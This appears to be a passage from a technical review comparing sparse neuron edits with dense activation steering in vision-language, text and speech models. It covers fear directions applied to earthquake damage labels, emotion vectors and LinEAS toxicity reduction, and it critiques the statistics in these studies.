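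The loss of nine fearful images is more convincing than the index. Zhou compared it with the losses from 80 control sets, 20 of each of the four kinds, which averaged 0.3 images. Neurons selected with shuffled labels had the highest upper 95% limit, at 3.5 images. The p-value was 0.048 against each kind of control and 0.012 against all 80 sets together, the lowest values possible with so few sets.

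For the dense intervention, Zhou added half of v to the hidden state after each of layers 22 to 24. This raised the share of "fear" answers on the test images by 45.7 points, compared with 8.6 for a random direction of the same length. On the images he had used to choose the strength, the same setting raised the share by only 7.5 points, from 5.4% to 12.9%, and he doesn't explain the difference.

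The range of usable strengths was also narrow. Adding all of v instead of half lowered balanced accuracy on those selection images from 61.1% to 33.9%, where chance is 25%. A sadness direction made the model answer "sad" almost every time at every positive strength tested. On photographs, removing the neurons had a small, selective effect, while the dense directions had large effects that easily became destructive.

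### The same interventions on damaged buildings

Zhou then applied the interventions, without adjusting them, to a different task. The model wrote a structured description of each of 65 buildings from photographs taken after earthquakes, then used that description with similar cases and inspection rules to label the building green, yellow or red. Red means unsafe and was the correct label for 37 of the buildings. Fear tends to make people more cautious, and Zhou wanted to know whether it would do the same to the model.

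The table gives the number of buildings labelled red, calculated from the reported rates. Discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c) mean the same as in the recognition tests, with "red" in place of "sad".

| Intervention | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Others flagged (of 28) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear neurons doubled | 11 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Fear neurons set to zero | 11 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.07 |
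| Random neurons from the same layers | 9 | 0 | 1.44 | 1.39 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

Adding the fear direction raised the share of unsafe buildings that the model flagged from 27.0% to 75.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero. Adding a happiness direction at the same strength led the model to flag only one more unsafe building. Zhou tested only one random direction at this strength, but chance is unlikely to explain why the fear direction added 18 buildings and the random one added two. He couldn't tell whether the effect was specific to fear or common to negative emotions, because he had no usable sadness direction for comparison.

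Doubling the fear neurons and setting them to zero both added one correct flag and one false alarm. If these neurons promoted caution, the two operations should have had opposite effects, so the extra flags are probably noise. The 95% confidence interval for doubling runs from −13 to +19 points, so the gain could be as large as seven buildings, still well below the 18 from the dense direction.

Zhou concludes that the fear direction moved the criterion and did not improve discrimination. The evidence that the criterion moved is strong, since c fell by about 1.5. The fall in d′ from 1.52 to 1.03 is less reliable because the unmodified model had no false alarms, so its d′ depends on a correction. With a single false alarm, the unmodified model's d′ would have been 1.03, the same as after steering. The random direction lowered d′ slightly more than the fear direction did. After subtraction the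 model flagged nothing, so the −0.11 in the table comes entirely from the correction.

### Side effects and a simpler alternative

The fear direction had almost all its effect while the model was describing the photographs. When steered only at that stage, the model flagged 17 more unsafe buildings, compared with 18 more when it was steered throughout. When steered only at the decision stage, with the descriptions and retrieved material held fixed, it flagged one more unsafe building.

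The descriptions' average severity score rose by 1.55 when Zhou added the fear direction and by 1.29 when he subtracted it, even though subtracting it made the labels milder. The reported construction type matched in only 27 of the 65 cases; the comparison was apparently with descriptions written without steering. Fear shouldn't change whether a building is described as wood or brick, so the direction probably altered much more than the model's caution.

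Zhou also tried a simpler way to get more red labels, by lowering the probability threshold at which the model's output counts as "red". He set the threshold to give 38 red labels, as many as with steering. His figures imply that 25 of these were correct, compared with 28 of the 38 under steering. He presents this difference of only three buildings as a practical reason to steer. On his broader measure of accuracy over the three labels, only one of 24 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

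### Differences in size, layer and operation

Zhou's neuron edits and dense additions are harder to compare because they changed the hidden state by different amounts. The dense additions had lengths of about 16 to 30 per layer, or roughly 7% of the hidden state's length. If the three additions pointed in nearly the same direction, their sum had a length between 50 and 90.

Zhou doesn't report how much doubling the neurons changed the hidden state, but we can estimate it roughly. If each layer's MLP update has a length of 100 and its 18,944 neurons contribute equally in unrelated directions, doubling 256 of them would change the hidden state by 100 × √(256/18,944), or about 12. On these assumptions, the dense change was four to seven times as large. Neurons selected for fear may be more active than average, which would narrow the gap, but there is no evidence that the two changes were equal.

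The neuron set was also very small, with 0.05% of the language model's neurons, a tenth of the usual share in the audio studies. In the speech experiments by Zhao and colleagues, even changing 0.1% of neurons had only a weak effect. The 0.05% set was spread over layers 17 to 27, with only 51 neurons in layers 22 to 24, where Zhou applied the direction. Neurons in layers 25 to 27 can't have contributed to a direction measured in earlier layers.

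The operations differed as well. Doubling has little effect on activations near zero, and fear neurons may have activations near zero when the model processes an image of a cracked wall. Dense steering adds the same vector whether or not the model has detected anything frightening. The experiment therefore compares multiplication with addition as much as it compares sparse with dense steering.

Zhou could separate these differences by adding a constant to the products of the 256 neurons, or by doubling only the part of the hidden state already along the fear direction. He could also choose strengths at which both methods raise the share of "fear" answers on photographs equally, and then compare the results on buildings. He reports what happened on photographs when he weakened the fear neurons, but not when he doubled them. In the audio-language models, deactivation had a much larger effect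 than scaling, so doubling may have been weak even on the task he selected the neurons for.

Zhou also offers the overlap between neuron sets as evidence. The fear neurons shared one member with a set selected for unsafe buildings and none with a set selected for severe damage, while the two building sets shared four. He calculates that chance would produce 1.15 shared neurons, assuming that all 256 fear neurons were in the three layers he compared. If he used the original set, which has 51 neurons in those layers, the expected number is 0.23. Fear neurons could also influence the decision without being in the other sets, because later neurons take as input what they add to the residual stream.

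The results therefore suggest that some of the model's fear answers depended on these 256 neurons, but doubling them didn't reproduce the effect of a larger dense change on another task. The results don't rule out that another small set could.

Geometry suggests that a small neuron set will cause more side effects than a dense steering direction when both push the hidden state equally far along that direction. Even with the best multipliers, 95 randomly chosen columns can reproduce on average only 2.7% of the squared length of an arbitrary direction in a layer's 3,584-dimensional hidden state. Moving the state by 20 along that direction would then also move it by about 120 perpendicular to it. Columns chosen for their relation to the attribute should do better, but selection by firing rate does not take into account how well the columns align with the direction.

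### Emotion directions in other vision-language models

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) provides the strongest evidence that dense directions can be specific. Xing, Liu and colleagues took a model's average hidden state for each of six emotions, subtracted the average over all six, and removed directions along which neutral examples vary. They added the resulting vector at every image token while the model processed an image of a face showing some emotion.

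The table gives the change in log-probability of the added emotion, followed by the average change for the other five. "From faces" and "from stories" refer to the material used to compute the vectors. All tests used photographs of facial expressions from the AffectNet collection.

| Model | Vector from faces | Vector from stories | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
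| InternVL3.5-8B | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

Adding an emotion's vector made that emotion more probable in every model and the others less probable on average. Subtracting the vectors reversed the pattern, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, but this doesn't always change the answer, because an emotion that starts at 0.1% would reach only 14%.

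These were large interventions, with vectors half as long as the average hidden state. Qwen3-VL also responded to vectors about 10% as long as the average hidden state, which is closer to the relative size Zhou used in each layer. These smaller vectors raised the log-probability of the added emotion by 1.66 and lowered that of the others by 0.33.

To test specificity, Xing and colleagues also asked Qwen3-VL for the gender of the person in the photograph. Emotion vectors changed 47% of its answers about emotion but only 2% of its answers about gender. This is some evidence of specificity, but gender may be an easier question that the model answers with more confidence, so that any disturbance would change fewer answers. A harder unrelated question, such as the person's age, would be a better check. The changed emotion answers also may not be the emotion that the vector was meant to add.

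The vectors did change answers to a more closely related question, whether a face is dangerous or safe. Anger and fear vectors made Qwen3-VL more likely to judge the face dangerous, and happiness vectors made it more likely to judge it safe. This fits the result on damaged buildings. It also makes specificity harder to define, because someone who wants a model to recognise more fear may not want it to detect more danger, but the model may represent the two together.

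The vectors from faces and from stories had similar effects, even though their cosine similarity was only about 0.25 in Qwen3-VL. So an attribute has no single correct dense direction, just as it has no single correct list of neurons. To find what the directions have in common, Xing and colleagues aligned the three models and averaged their vectors. The averages for six emotions span a five-dimensional space once their common part is removed. Adding only the part of a Qwen3-VL vector that lies in this space raised the target emotion slightly more than adding the whole vector did, and adding the rest had very little effect.

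A few directions are enough to control emotion in these models, but each direction may involve many neurons.

### Dense steering in text-to-speech

Dense steering can also change a voice while leaving most words intact. In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered text-to-speech models that generate the whole sound gradually over several steps. They computed the average difference between activations for emotional and neutral recordings at each position in the speech. They then steered the model with each difference alone, used emotion2vec to judge the resulting speech, and combined the 200 best differences into a weighted average s for each layer.

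To add an emotion, they replace each activation x with

x′ = r(x + αs)

where α is the strength and r rescales the result to the original length of x. If x has a length of 10 and they add a perpendicular vector of length 5, the sum has a length of 11.2, so they shrink it by about 11%. To remove an emotion, they instead subtract a multiple of s that depends on how far x already extends along it. A dense direction can therefore be used either additively or in proportion to what is present.

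Xie and colleagues describe this as changing a subset of activations, but the subset consists of positions in the speech, not neurons. They add the combined vector at every position.

The table gives averages over six emotions. Emotion similarity compares the speech with emotional recordings, first using emotion2vec and then SenseVoice, another speech model.

| System | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Emotion similarity |
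|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS, unsteered | 2.14% | 0.66 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
| F5-TTS, steered | 2.79% | 0.64 | 0.29 / 0.26 |
| E2-TTS, unsteered | 2.71% | 0.64 | 0.05 / 0.08 |
| E2-TTS, steered | 3.28% | 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.28 |
| CosyVoice2, written instructions | 2.53% | 0.73 | 0.24 / 0.27 |
| CosyVoice2, steered | 2.83% | 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.29 |

Steering F5-TTS and E2-TTS made the speech much closer to the emotional recordings and raised the word error rate by less than one percentage point. Xie and colleagues used emotion2vec to help choose the vectors, so the similar gains under SenseVoice are important evidence that the improvement doesn't depend only on emotion2vec's scoring. However, the main comparison doesn't include steering along a random direction. Here too, the safe range is limited, as they used a strength of α = 2 and found that a strength of 3 could make speech unintelligible.

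These models, like IndexTTS2, receive the text as input, so the much larger losses in Qwen2.5-Omni under neuron scaling don't show that dense steering does less damage. A fair test would apply both methods to the same model. The study of IndexTTS2 came closest, but it compared a dense direction with sparse autoencoder features, not neurons.

CosyVoice2 accepts written descriptions of an emotion, so steering can be compared with prompting. Steering produced slightly more emotion than written instructions did but preserved the speaker's voice less well. This comparison is rough because the scores for instructions come from published demonstration clips, which may be among the system's best. The comparison with three systems trained on emotion labels has the same problem. Their clips had word error rates of 13% to 19% and slightly lower emotion similarity than clips from the steered models.

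### Learning which values to change

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, let training decide how many values to change. Their method, LinEAS, gives each activation value z its own multiplier and shift:

z′ = ωz + b

A scale of ω = 1 and a shift of b = 0 leave the model unchanged. To reduce toxic text, the method used activations from 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences to train ω and b so that the toxic sentences' activations would resemble the non-toxic ones. For each activation, it sorts the values from each group and penalises the squared differences between matching ranks. Suppose an activation is 1 and 3 in two toxic sentences and 2 and 6 in two non-toxic ones. Adding 2 to the toxic values gives 3 and 5, which have the right average but too little spread, while doubling them gives 2 and 6.

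All layers train together, so each layer's changes are fitted to those in the others. An optional penalty pulls most multipliers back to 1 and most shifts back to 0, leaving a small set of values to change. Rodríguez and colleagues report better results with this penalty than with two earlier steering methods, while changing 100 or 1,000 times fewer values. They call these values neurons, but in the main experiments the values are coordinates after a normalisation step, not inside the MLP. Even so, the result is evidence that steering doesn't have to be dense to work, at least when training chooses both the values and the size of each change.

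Rodríguez and colleagues also compared LinEAS with prompting and fine-tuning in text models. The instruction "Continue the text in a non-toxic way:" didn't help and sometimes increased toxicity. LinEAS without the sparsity penalty lowered toxicity by a factor of 5.5 in Gemma2-2B. In that model and in a small Qwen model, it matched or beat fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, even though the fine-tuning used the toxicity classifier from the final test as its reward. But the fine-tuning used only 32 sentences, which is very little data, and a single instruction is a weak test of prompting. Adding a constant dense vector also lowered toxicity, but it damaged the models so much that the researchers disregarded the result, since random text isn't toxic either.

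The speech experiments by Zhao and colleagues partly compare neuron sets in a multimodal model with prompting. Both clips in each pair of their listening test were generated from the same instruction, and listeners preferred the clips made with amplified neurons, so amplification can improve on that instruction alone. This result doesn't show whether a better instruction, or fine-tuning on the successful conversions used to select the neurons, would have worked as well with fewer wrong words.

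The prompt mattered a lot in Zhou's building task. The model flagged none of the 37 unsafe buildings with an earlier prompt, but flagged ten after he added an explicit output format and two worked examples. He compares steering with a lower output threshold but not with a prompt that tells the model to err on the side of caution, which would be the easiest alternative to try.

### Variation between models and inputs

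A comparison in one model may not hold in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods (DoLa, function vectors and task vectors) on up to 36 text models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tried each method on only a handful of models. Many of the 36 showed no improvement, and some got worse. These methods differ from emotion directions, so the failures don't predict how often emotion steering will fail, but they do show that success in one or two models is weak evidence that a method will work in others.

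Effects also vary between inputs to the same model. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, adding the fear direction changed 40 of the 65 building labels, two of them to milder ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites studies of text models in which vectors worked on average but had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some inputs. The vectors also tended to work less well when the prompt differed from those used to compute them. Transferring the fear direction from photographs of people to damaged buildings was therefore a demanding test, and it worked in the only model Zhou tried.
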